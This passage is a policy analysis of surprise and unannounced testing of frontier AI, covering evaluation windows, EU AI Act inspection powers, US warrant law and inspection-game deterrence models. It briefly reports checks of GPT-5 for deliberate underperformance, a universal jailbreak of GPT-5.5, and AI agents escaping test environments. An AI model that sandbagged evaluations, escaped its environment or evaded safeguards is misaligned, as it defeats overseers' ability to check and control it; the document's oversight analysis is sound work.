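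The commentator thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that a few days is not enough time for outside testers, though he says he would probably have supported the model's release after proper testing. Anthropic says that UK AISI's findings largely agreed with its own and that it is still interested in working with Apollo. Anthropic based its decision to release the model mainly on internal tests, which outsiders had little time to check.

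### The norm of 20 working days

Two documents suggest how long outside tests should take. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary for "substantially novel systems", as miclchen quotes it. A minor update to a familiar model may need less time.

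GPT-5 is the only model in the table that could have met this norm. By miclchen's dates, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, exactly 20 working days later. METR's evaluation took about three of those four weeks. UK AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 were 15% of the norm, and CAISI's week was about a quarter. Even if Apollo had kept its access until the day before the release, it would have had only eight working days.

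The extra time with GPT-5 seems to have been useful. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that greater access and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models. The additional days don't fully explain the improvement, because METR also had deeper access. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and getting OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading.

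Developers have practical reasons for keeping testing windows short. Charnock and colleagues point out that a long test can delay a release and requires staff to supervise it. Giving outsiders a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests is also a security risk. And a developer may keep changing the model throughout the 20 days, so that the version tested differs too much from the one released.

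Competition makes each of these problems worse. If a company releases a model every month or two, as thezvi says Anthropic now does, a four-week test takes up between half and nearly all of the time between releases. Companies could start the test earlier, but the checkpoint would then be less like the final product. Charnock and colleagues think standard procedures and a dedicated contact person could reduce the burden on staff. These measures would not help if the model is still changing during the test, because the tester would also need to check the final version.

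A 20-day window would give testers time for more thorough tests, but it wouldn't surprise the developer, which might even have longer to study the questions in its logs. Unannounced tests are meant to keep the developer from preparing for the tester.

### What governments have agreed with developers

The US government began testing partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 through the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A government spokesperson told Axios that the two older partnerships continue under updated memorandums (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

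*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the main public account of the terms. It was published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and its staff can work in classified environments. Experts from other parts of government may take part. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

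The announcement omits most of the details needed to judge whether a test could surprise a company. NIST does not give a minimum length of access or a notice period, or say who chooses the date or the checkpoint. The word "frequently" also leaves it unclear how often developers keep the safeguards on. The agreements cover assessment after release, when CAISI could in principle use ordinary accounts, but NIST does not say whether CAISI may do this without telling the developer.

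UK AISI has had deep access to some models. According to eWeek, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information. The researchers had also tried to defeat early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. A year later, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute until after release, when any problems the institute found would be too late to fix before launch.

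Even a tester with access before release may not get to check the final safeguards. UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a general method of getting past its protections against cyber misuse. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI was unable to verify the final version itself.

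Private testers depend on the developer's consent as well. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and that it understood the purpose was to protect confidential information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information.

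Neither NIST's announcement nor METR's account of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol mentions a right to test without notice. Outsiders can still test a model without notice once it is public. METR sometimes evaluates released models without the developer's involvement, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two such tests from early 2025, on the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had published the weights, so anyone with suitable computers could run the models for as long as they liked without DeepSeek granting access.

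## Which authorities may test without warning?

A voluntary agreement gives a government only the access the developer accepts, so a government needs a legal power to test without warning when the developer objects. In the European Union, that power depends on whether the target is a model or a system. A general-purpose model is the trained network, such as GPT-5.6. A system is the product a company builds around a model, such as ChatGPT with its interface, filters and monitoring. EU authorities may inspect many AI systems without warning, but the European Commission has to request access to a model in writing.

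### EU inspections of AI systems

The power to inspect and test without warning comes from Regulation 2019/1020, an EU law on checking ordinary products such as toys and machines. Article 14(4) lists the minimum powers that each member state must give its market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU rules. Point (d) covers "unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks of products". Point (e) lets officials enter any premises that a company uses for its business. Point (j) lets them acquire samples, "including under a cover identity", and reverse-engineer them. An inspector can therefore buy a toy as an ordinary shopper and take it apart in a laboratory before the manufacturer knows about the test.

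The European Commission's *Article 74* gives the current text of the AI Act provision that extends these powers to software. Wherever the older regulation refers to a product, authorities must read the word as including every AI system that the Act covers. Paragraph 5 lets them use the powers in points (d) and (j) remotely. The Act doesn't define a remote sample of a chatbot, but the natural reading is an account that an official opens under an assumed name. That reading would give the customer-account test from the first section a legal basis.

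Authorities must use these powers in proportion to the possible harm, and a member state may require them to get a court's approval first. Article 18 also gives companies at least ten working days to respond before an authority takes a measure against them, except in urgent cases. This is best read as a right to be heard before an order to fix or withdraw a product, because applying it to inspections would conflict with the word "unannounced" in Article 14.

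Companies do get warning of other forms of access under Article 74. For high-risk systems, a legal category that includes some tools used in policing and border control, authorities can get the developer's documentation and training data. They can see source code only after a reasoned request, and only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient.

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains. Article 60 provides for checks on these real-world tests. A company is running such a test if it tries an unfinished recruitment tool on real applicants, but not if it tests the tool only on its own servers.

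### The AI Office as an inspector

Until 2026 these powers belonged mainly to national authorities. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the amendments made the European Commission's AI Office solely responsible for systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The Office also covers AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, while a national authority supervises an airline's chatbot that runs on OpenAI's model.

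*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, lists systems that stay outside the responsibility of the EU's AI Office even when the same company made the system and its underlying model. They include AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, and systems used by courts, police, border authorities and financial institutions.

The new Article 75a, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, gives the Office all the powers in Article 14(4). For example, if the Office suspects that a companion chatbot manipulates its users, an official could open an account under a false name and talk to the chatbot for a month. The Office may do this before it opens an investigation, so the company need not know. Once it opens an investigation, it must notify the company, which can then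 expect a visit, so the Office has to make any secret visit before that point.

Before an inspection, the Office must inform the national authority of the country concerned. It must also tell the company the purpose of the visit, the possible fines and the company's right to go to court, but only when it carries out the inspection. If national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary. Inspectors can then copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company obstructs them.

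Sealing a room does little to protect evidence on a server that staff can reach from home. Article 75a also lets the Office order a company to keep all the data the Office needs, which is the closest digital equivalent to a seal. But the order only helps if it arrives before anyone deletes the data, so the Office would want to serve it as soon as it reveals itself to the company.

Location is a bigger obstacle, because inspectors may enter only premises in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic develop their models mainly in the United States. On a surprise visit to an office in Dublin, inspectors might find policy staff and sales records, but nobody who trained the model or runs its filters. The Office can demand documents wherever the company stores them, but it does so through a request or a decision, which gives the company time to prepare its answer.

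The inspections also check compliance with the rules for systems, which do not cover every danger. Those rules include a ban on harmful manipulation, enforced since 2 August 2026, and a duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine, which has applied since the same day. Most duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 or later. The risk that a chatbot could explain how to make a nerve agent falls mainly under the separate rules for models, which require developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce chemical and biological risks. The EU's strongest powers to inspect without warning are therefore separate from its rules on the most dangerous capabilities.

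Evidence gathered under one set of rules may be usable under the other. Article 75a limits the use of information from an inspection to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the AI Act contains both sets of rules. If an official with a cover account happened to receive a dangerous chemical recipe, the Office could probably use it as a reason to examine the model.

### How the Commission gets access to a model

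The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model on two grounds. The Office may check whether a developer complies with the Act if the answers to its earlier information requests are insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The second ground is faster because it does not require an information request first.

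On either ground, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards. The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the period for providing access and the fines for refusing.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the practical details. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means of access and the time limit. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, source code and everything the developer's employees can reach. It can also set a minimum speed and volume of use, which would remove the rate limits that make large tests difficult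 on a customer account.

The regulation sets no minimum or maximum time for providing access. Its 21-day minimum applies instead to a developer's written reply to preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. In principle the Commission could order access within two or three days. But the period starts only on the next working day, and a developer can ask for an extension if it gives reasons. The Commission must also consider the developer's right to be heard when it sets the limit.

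An evaluation under Article 92 can therefore be short-notice but never unannounced. The developer learns who will run the test and roughly when it will start, which are two of the four things an auditor can hide. It may also object to outside experts it considers not independent enough. The stated purpose reveals part of the third thing, the scope. The fourth, the test items, can stay secret because the Commission may order the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do.

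That last power makes up for some of the lost surprise, because the developer can't read the questions and block those specific ones. With access to the weights, evaluators could also run the model without the developer's filters, so the warning would matter mainly for tests of safeguards.

The European Commission cannot make surprise inspections of companies in their role as model developers. Its question-and-answer page lists its powers as information requests, access for evaluations, orders to reduce risks, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that offers both a model and a chatbot can still receive a surprise visit because of the chatbot.

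### What the EU has used so far

The AI Office calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not sufficient. Those powers have applied since 2 August 2026, and the Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information".

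One set of requests asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that Brussels had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Reporting matters for inspections because an authority can't time a visit to investigate an incident it doesn't know about.

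In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Lawyers may first have to settle whether the Act covers the incidents. Experts cited by Hardwareluxx doubt that the Act applies to tests of unreleased models, while a Commission official argues that it can if a model breaks out and affects the EU market.

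The Commission does raid technology companies under other laws. In December 2025 it spent four days inspecting the online retailer Temu in Ireland, without notice, under its rules on foreign subsidies. Unannounced inspections can still fail to obtain the records officials want. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that Temu failed to comply with several requests for documents, including some about its IT systems.

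Staffing may limit surprise inspections more than the law does. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the research group Pour Demain. The report found the EU AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Unannounced audits of medical software

EU law already requires unannounced audits of some AI developers, because it treats software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. Under Annex IX of the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), a notified body (an independent organisation that certifies devices) must audit the manufacturer without notice at least once every five years. It must not show the manufacturer its plan for these visits. Auditors test samples of the device against its technical documentation, and may also take samples from the market. For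 an AI tool that looks for tumours in scans, this could mean checking that hospitals are using the version the notified body approved.

The requirement followed a scandal in which the French company PIP filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so PIP could hide the evidence beforehand. The Commission recommended unannounced visits in 2013. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt* (2017) that the older law had not imposed a general duty to make them, but the new regulation made them compulsory.

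An auditor who needs a visa can't arrive unexpectedly if the manufacturer first has to write an invitation. The Commission's 2013 recommendation therefore advised notified bodies to obtain an invitation in advance, with the date left blank. AI auditors would face a similar problem with access, so a developer could vet them and prepare their accounts months ahead, without knowing when the auditors would use them.

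These audits cover only part of medical AI. Makers of software in the lowest risk class generally certify their own products, so no notified body visits them. A general chatbot does not become a medical device just because people ask it about their symptoms, since the legal definition depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. The audited company also hires and pays the notified body, the same arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat.

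### The American executive order and the RAISE Act

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that set up a voluntary, partly classified programme for testing frontier models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the programme is voluntary only in name. He points out that the government had Anthropic's Fable model withdrawn from public use, and that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. He thinks this amounts to a licensing system whose requirements nobody knows, even the officials who run it.

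Ball criticizes how the administration carried out the policy, though he agrees that the risks are serious. If he is right, developers can't easily refuse a test. But power over a release doesn't by itself let an authority test without warning. A company that needs approval offers its model for testing when it is ready to sell it, so it knows a test is coming and has a great deal to lose by failing. The studies of police checkpoints and fish markets suggest that people exploit predictable checks most when they benefit from evading them.

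An executive order directs federal agencies, but without a statute behind it, it can't give them a right to enter a private company. The government may also lack the staff to do the testing. Ball cites reports that CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the spring and could not communicate with other agencies.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Officials could use an incident report to decide where to look, but a duty to report does not allow anyone to enter a developer's premises or test its model in secret.

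### Warrants and surprise in US law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing company in Idaho refused to let a workplace safety inspector look around because the inspector had no warrant. The Supreme Court agreed with the owner, although the safety law allowed inspections without a warrant.

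The government had argued that it needed to inspect without warrants to preserve surprise. The Court replied that inspectors could get a warrant *ex parte*, meaning that a judge hears only the government's side and the company isn't told. The inspector doesn't need evidence that the company has broken the law, and can instead show that a general and neutral plan selected it, for example a random draw among firms in a dangerous industry.

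An inspection that requires a warrant can therefore still be unannounced. Congress could pass a law letting a federal agency pick AI developers at random, obtain a warrant without telling them and arrive the same day. The agency would move a little more slowly and have to justify the scope of its search to a judge, but the developer would have no more warning than if there were no warrant.

The US Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries. It set three conditions for them in *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a Brooklyn junkyard where police had checked for stolen car parts. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The law must also provide an adequate substitute for a warrant, by making clear to owners that inspections will occur and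 by limiting the time, place and scope of those inspections.

*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception. The city required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and punished those that refused. The Court struck the rule down because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. The Court refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, and noted that it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. But it said police could still get an *ex parte* warrant for a surprise inspection, or guard a register until a hearing if they suspected someone would alter it.

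Some tests may not need a warrant. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Court held that a detective who browsed in a public bookshop and bought magazines had not carried out a search or a seizure. The same is probably true of an official who opens a chatbot account and asks questions, as any customer might. A demand for other customers' conversations or the company's internal logs is much more like the demand for hotel registers in *Patel*.

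### Is frontier AI closely regulated?

The case for treating frontier AI like mining or firearms starts with the danger it poses. In *Patel*, the Court emphasised that nothing about running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to public welfare, whereas a model that could help someone make a nerve agent does pose such a risk. Staff can also alter digital records in seconds, which strengthens the argument that inspectors can't wait.

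A new industry can also be subject to warrantless inspection. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld warrantless inspections of mines, the Court rejected the idea that only the length of time an industry has been regulated matters. It reasoned that such a test would absurdly exclude new and dangerous industries, such as nuclear power. Supporters of AI inspections could make the same argument.

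On the other side, the exception assumes that a person who enters a heavily regulated business accepts close government supervision, and American AI developers have entered a business with few binding federal rules. A voluntary testing programme doesn't change that. The unwritten licensing system that Ball describes would struggle to meet *Burger*'s third condition, which requires clear limits on what inspectors may do. Unlike a search of a mine, an inspection of an AI developer could also expose the private conversations of millions of customers.

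The necessity condition may be the hardest to satisfy. If a judge can issue a secret warrant within hours, the government has to explain why that is too slow. It could argue that a developer can switch on filters in minutes, but a developer that doesn't know about the warrant has no reason to do so. The argument against warrantless inspections is therefore stronger under current law. A detailed federal licensing statute could change that, though *ex parte* warrants would give Congress most of the benefit of surprise with far less legal risk.

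### The United Kingdom, China and South Korea

UK AISI tests models by agreement and has no statutory power to enter a developer's premises. The data protection regulator and the communications regulator, Ofcom, have such powers, but not for general tests of whether a model is dangerous. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the data protection regulator normally gives at least seven days' notice before it inspects how an organisation handles personal data. It can give less notice, or none, if it suspects a breach and explains the urgency. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can require a live demonstration of an online service's algorithms, but must give seven days' notice.

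China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, let the authorities inspect providers. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate, explain their training data and algorithms, and supply technical support. It sets no notice period, so it neither rules out nor requires spot checks.

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, the science ministry can send officials to a company's offices to examine records if it suspects a violation or receives a complaint. A separate law on administrative investigations normally requires written notice seven days ahead, but officials may present the notice on arrival if an earlier warning could lead someone to destroy evidence. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines under the AI Basic Act.

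### Powers and notice compared

| Authority | Power | Notice to the company | Use or status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU national authorities | Inspect AI systems on site or remotely; acquire samples under a cover identity | None, though some countries may require a court's approval | AI Act enforcement began in August 2026 |
| EU AI Office, for systems | The same powers over systems built on the provider's own model and AI in the largest platforms | None before an inspection; the national authority hears first | The Commission says it has sent OpenAI and Anthropic only information requests |
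| EU AI Office, for models | Evaluate a model, with access up to its weights | A written request with a deadline; no fixed minimum | As above |
| EU notified bodies | Audit makers of certified medical software and test samples | None | Compulsory at least once every five years |
| US federal government | Voluntary testing under the June 2026 order | The developer submits the model, so it knows | Ball reports restrictions on releases of Fable and GPT-5.6 |
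| New York | Require safety disclosures and incident reports | Not a power to test | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| UK data protection regulator | Inspect the handling of personal data | Usually seven days; less or none in urgent cases | In force, but not a test of dangerous capabilities |
| Chinese authorities | Inspect generative AI services | No period set | In force since August 2023 |
| South Korean science ministry | Enter offices and examine records | Usually seven days; none if evidence is at risk | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |

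## How often should surprise tests come, and when?

An authority that may arrive without notice must still decide how often to visit and when. Researchers study this choice with inspection games, mathematical models in which an inspector with few visits faces a firm that chooses when to break a rule. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) developed an early one at the RAND Corporation. Its inspector could examine only a fixed number of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental protection.

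### Why the best schedule is random

Suppose an inspector can visit a firm once during a two-month period, and a visit always catches a violation committed in the same month. The firm can break the rule once. It gains 1 if it isn't caught and loses 1 if it is. If the inspector always comes in the first month, or always in the second, the firm breaks the rule in the other month and gains 1 without any risk.

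Suppose the inspector comes in the first month with probability *p*, and otherwise in the second. A firm that breaks the rule in the first month loses 1 with probability *p* and gains 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 − 2*p*. A firm that waits can see whether the inspector came in the first month. It can then safely break the rule and gain 1 if the inspector came, or obey and get 0 if not, so it gains *p* on average. The firm picks the better option, so the inspector does best by making the two equal, which happens when 1 − 2*p* = *p*, or *p* = 1/3. The firm's average gain is then 1/3. If the inspector tossed a coin instead, the firm would wait and gain 1/2 on average.

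The second month gets the higher probability because a visit deters the firm only until it has been made. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the general solution. With one visit in twelve months and a penalty ten times the gain, the inspector should come in each of the first eleven months with probability 1/22 and in the last with probability 1/2. The firm can still expect half the gain, but with four visits its expected gain falls to about 1%. Von Stengel also proves that the best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the firm plans, provided the penalty for each is proportional to its gain. The inspector can therefore follow it without knowing what the firm did in the months without a visit.

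If the number of visits is fixed, a firm can count them and do as it likes after the last one. A "memoryless" plan avoids this by keeping the chance of a visit the same every day, whatever has happened before. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes how software can draw up an approximately memoryless plan for a team of five inspectors. The number of visits varies under such a plan, so the authority needs some spare staff. With an average of four visits a year, about one year in twenty would have eight or more.

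The authority can publish the average frequency of visits and keep only the dates secret. In von Stengel's model, if the inspector announces the odds of a visit and is bound by them, a firm obeys for as long as visits remain. But Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, find that random visits lose their advantage if the inspector can't commit to the odds. An inspector who expects firms to comply is tempted to save money by skipping visits, and firms can't easily tell whether a visit was skipped or never drawn. Predictable visits then work better, because everyone notices a missed date. Achim and Knoepfle suggest having separate people plan and carry out inspections, with records of the draw that the public can check. For AI, an independent body could draw the dates and publish them at the end of the year.

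### How many visits deter a violation

A firm that commits a violation gains *G* if it escapes detection. If caught, it loses that gain and pays a fine *F*. Its average profit from the violation is therefore (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*, where *p* is the chance of being caught. This profit is zero when *p* = *G*/(*G* + *F*), so any higher chance deters the firm. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for a country considering breaking an arms treaty.

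Suppose an AI developer has a yearly turnover of 10 billion euros and faces a maximum fine of 3%, or 300 million. It could gain 30 million by switching off an expensive chemistry filter for 30 days. The threshold is 30/(30 + 300), or 9.1%. The 3% matches the EU's limit for model developers, but the example is hypothetical because the Commission can't make unannounced visits to companies in their role as model developers.

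With an average of four memoryless visits a year, the chance of at least one during the 30 days is 1 − e^(−4 × 30/365), or 28%. That would be more than enough if every visit detected the violation. If the four visits came on known, evenly spaced dates, the developer could switch the filter off the day after one visit and back on well before the next, with no risk of a visit while it was off.

But a visit can miss a violation. If it detects the violation only 30% of the time, the total chance of detection falls to 8.4%, which is too low to deter the developer, who would make an average profit of about 2 million euros. Raising the average to about 4.4 visits a year would be enough to deter the violation.

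These figures assume that a second visit in the same 30 days would miss whatever the first one missed. If each visit had an independent 30% chance of detection, four visits would give a total of 9.4%, just over the threshold. Auditors can therefore benefit from changing their questions and methods each time.

The most important assumption is that a developer caught breaking the rule always pays the maximum fine. An authority might impose less, or a court might reduce the fine. The next table shows how many visits it would take to deter the same violation if the developer expected a smaller fine.

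| Expected fine (million euros) | Chance of being caught needed to deter | Visits needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9.1% | 4.4 |
| 150 | 16.7% | 9.9 |
| 100 | 23.1% | 18 |
| 60 | 33.3% | No number is enough |

The last row is impossible because even daily visits would catch the violation only 30% of the time. Better tests can help more than extra visits. With a fine of 300 million, doubling the detection rate to 60% would cut the visits needed from 4.4 to 2.

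The calculation also assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, caring only about average profit. A cautious company might comply even if the chance of being caught were much lower. A company close to bankruptcy might take the risk anyway, since it could not pay 300 million euros. Finally, the calculation assumes that the developer knows the odds and has nothing to fear from employees or journalists who might expose it.

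False accusations, which Avenhaus includes in his model, weaken deterrence because a firm can be punished even if it obeys the rules. If an honest developer had a 10% chance of a false alarm costing it 50 million euros, obeying the rules would cost it 5 million euros on average, and the threshold would rise from 9.1% to 10.6%.

An authority that can't reach the threshold may do better to give up some secrecy. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, argues that when police are few, announcing where they are at least stops speeding on those roads. Secrecy works better when police are plentiful or fines are high. In the example, two random visits a year would give a 4.5% chance of detection and deter nothing. The authority could instead announce that it will watch the chemistry filter closely in the month after each major release. The developer would have reason to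 keep the filter on that month, though not in the others.

### Random visits and visits after an event

An authority can also visit after an event, such as a release, an update, an incident or a tip. This lets it send scarce staff where a problem is more likely. How much the visit surprises the developer depends on who knows about the event first.

A visit triggered by a release is predictable but may still be worthwhile, since the authority knows least about a new model. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, find that scheduled reviews are best when the inspector mainly wants information, and random ones when the inspector mainly wants to make firms behave. For example, US aviation rules require some aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, while restaurant hygiene inspectors typically come at random because a restaurant could clean its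 kitchen just for a known date.

To catch unannounced updates, an auditor could ask the product the same small set of questions every day and start a larger test when the answers change. The developer would know it had changed the model, but not whether anyone had noticed.

An inspection prompted by an employee's tip can surprise a company most, if the company doesn't know that anyone has talked. Inspectors can also learn from a tip where to look, which makes them more likely to find the violation. But tips can be mistaken or malicious, and if inspectors go straight to one team's records, the company may work out who gave the tip.

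Incident reports usually come from the company itself, which has less reason to report if every report brings inspectors. Achim and Knoepfle's model addresses this with a lower fine for early disclosure. The inspector keeps visiting while the firm claims to comply, and punishes a false claim as heavily as possible. Achim and Knoepfle cite Boeing as a warning against relying on a company's own assurances. By 2018, the US aviation regulator was letting Boeing certify nearly all of its own work, and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

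If every visit followed an event, a developer could break the rules in quiet periods, or hide the events. Random visits remove the safety of quiet periods, but they need their own budget. If an authority can afford four visits a year and uses all of them on incidents by June, a developer that has counted them knows it won't be visited again until January.

### Matching the frequency to the rate of change

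Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a developer's work as often as it tends to change. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. Training runs, releases and incidents would each trigger a review of the decisions involved. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the product's settings and answers. An audit certificate would state which model version and safeguards it covers, and would lapse or be downgraded after a major change. There is no agreement yet on how big a change must be to count as major.

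Their reason is that audit findings go out of date, but the deterrence condition leads to a similar pattern. In the example, with the gain still at 30 million euros, deterring a violation that lasts a year would take only about one random visit every three years. Deterring one that lasts 30 days would take 4.4 visits a year, and one that lasts a single day about 130. Inspectors can't visit an office every three days, but software can easily send a chatbot test questions that often.

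A one-day violation would rarely be worth 30 million euros, though it might be if skipping a final safety check let the developer keep a launch date. If the gain builds up at 1 million euros a day, the threshold for a one-day violation falls to 0.3%, and about four visits a year would be enough. Very frequent checks are therefore most useful where a developer can gain a lot from a short violation.

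### Several violations, leaks and reputation

If a developer commits three violations worth 30 million euros each, and a single fine of at most 300 million covers them all, the chance of being caught needed to deter it rises from 9.1% to 23%. With four visits a year and an independent 30% chance of finding each violation, the chance of being caught for at least one is 18%. If inspectors have time to check just one of the three, that chance falls to 8.4%. An authority could restore deterrence by fining each violation separately.

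Random dates only work if they stay secret. Avenhaus reports that fines on Munich's public transport covered about half the cost of the ticket inspectors, and he suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before a check. In the AI example, if the developer learned of one visit in four beforehand and restored the filter in time, the 4.4 visits would be only as effective as 3.3, and the chance of detection would fall to about 7%.

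People can also learn a pattern without a leak. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), an earlier version of the Chilean fish-market study, found that vendors hid illegal fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable visits as under any other schedule. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) recommends that a computer, rather than individual security staff, make the random choices. An inspector of AI systems who picked dates by hand might avoid holidays or favour Tuesdays, and a developer could notice. Unpredictable dates also make it hard to keep inspectors busy between visits.

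Bad publicity can deter a developer more than a fine. Varas and colleagues model firms whose income depends on their reputation and whose inspection results are made public. If exposure would cost the developer another 700 million euros in lost business, the threshold would fall to 2.9%, and between one and two visits a year would deter it. This works only if the authority publishes what it finds and customers care, which they may not if they mainly want the cheapest model.

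### Failures nobody intended

Some violations are accidents. An update might disable a chemistry filter without anyone noticing, and the threat of a fine cannot make a developer stop a violation it doesn't know about. The threat can encourage the developer to test updates more carefully, but in Achim and Knoepfle's model even a firm that does its best sometimes fails to comply.

Inspections can still limit the harm from an accident by finding it sooner, and evenly spaced visits do this better than random ones. If every visit detects the fault, four evenly spaced visits a year find it after 46 days on average. Four memoryless visits a year take 91 days on average, because some of the gaps are very long. *When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities* (2023), a study of how to prevent drug shortages, calculates that as failures become more costly, the best plan is to inspect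 earlier and catch more of them.

An authority that worries about both accidents and cheating can combine fixed and random timing. Varas and colleagues find that the best mixture gives each firm a fixed quiet period after an inspection. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once, and the rest are equally likely to be visited on any day after that. The quiet period would be risky for AI, because a developer could switch off a filter during it without risking an inspection. Regular automated tests could check for accidental faults instead, leaving inspectors free to visit at random throughout the year.

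## How can a test be hidden from the company?

Keeping the date secret is of little use if the developer recognises the test when it arrives. If the product has been released, the tester can pose as an ordinary customer. An unreleased model has no customers, but the tester may still be able to conceal the questions or the date of the test.

### A covert test of a released chatbot

Suppose an auditor wants to test whether a chatbot still refuses to help people make nerve agents, without the developer knowing until the test is over.

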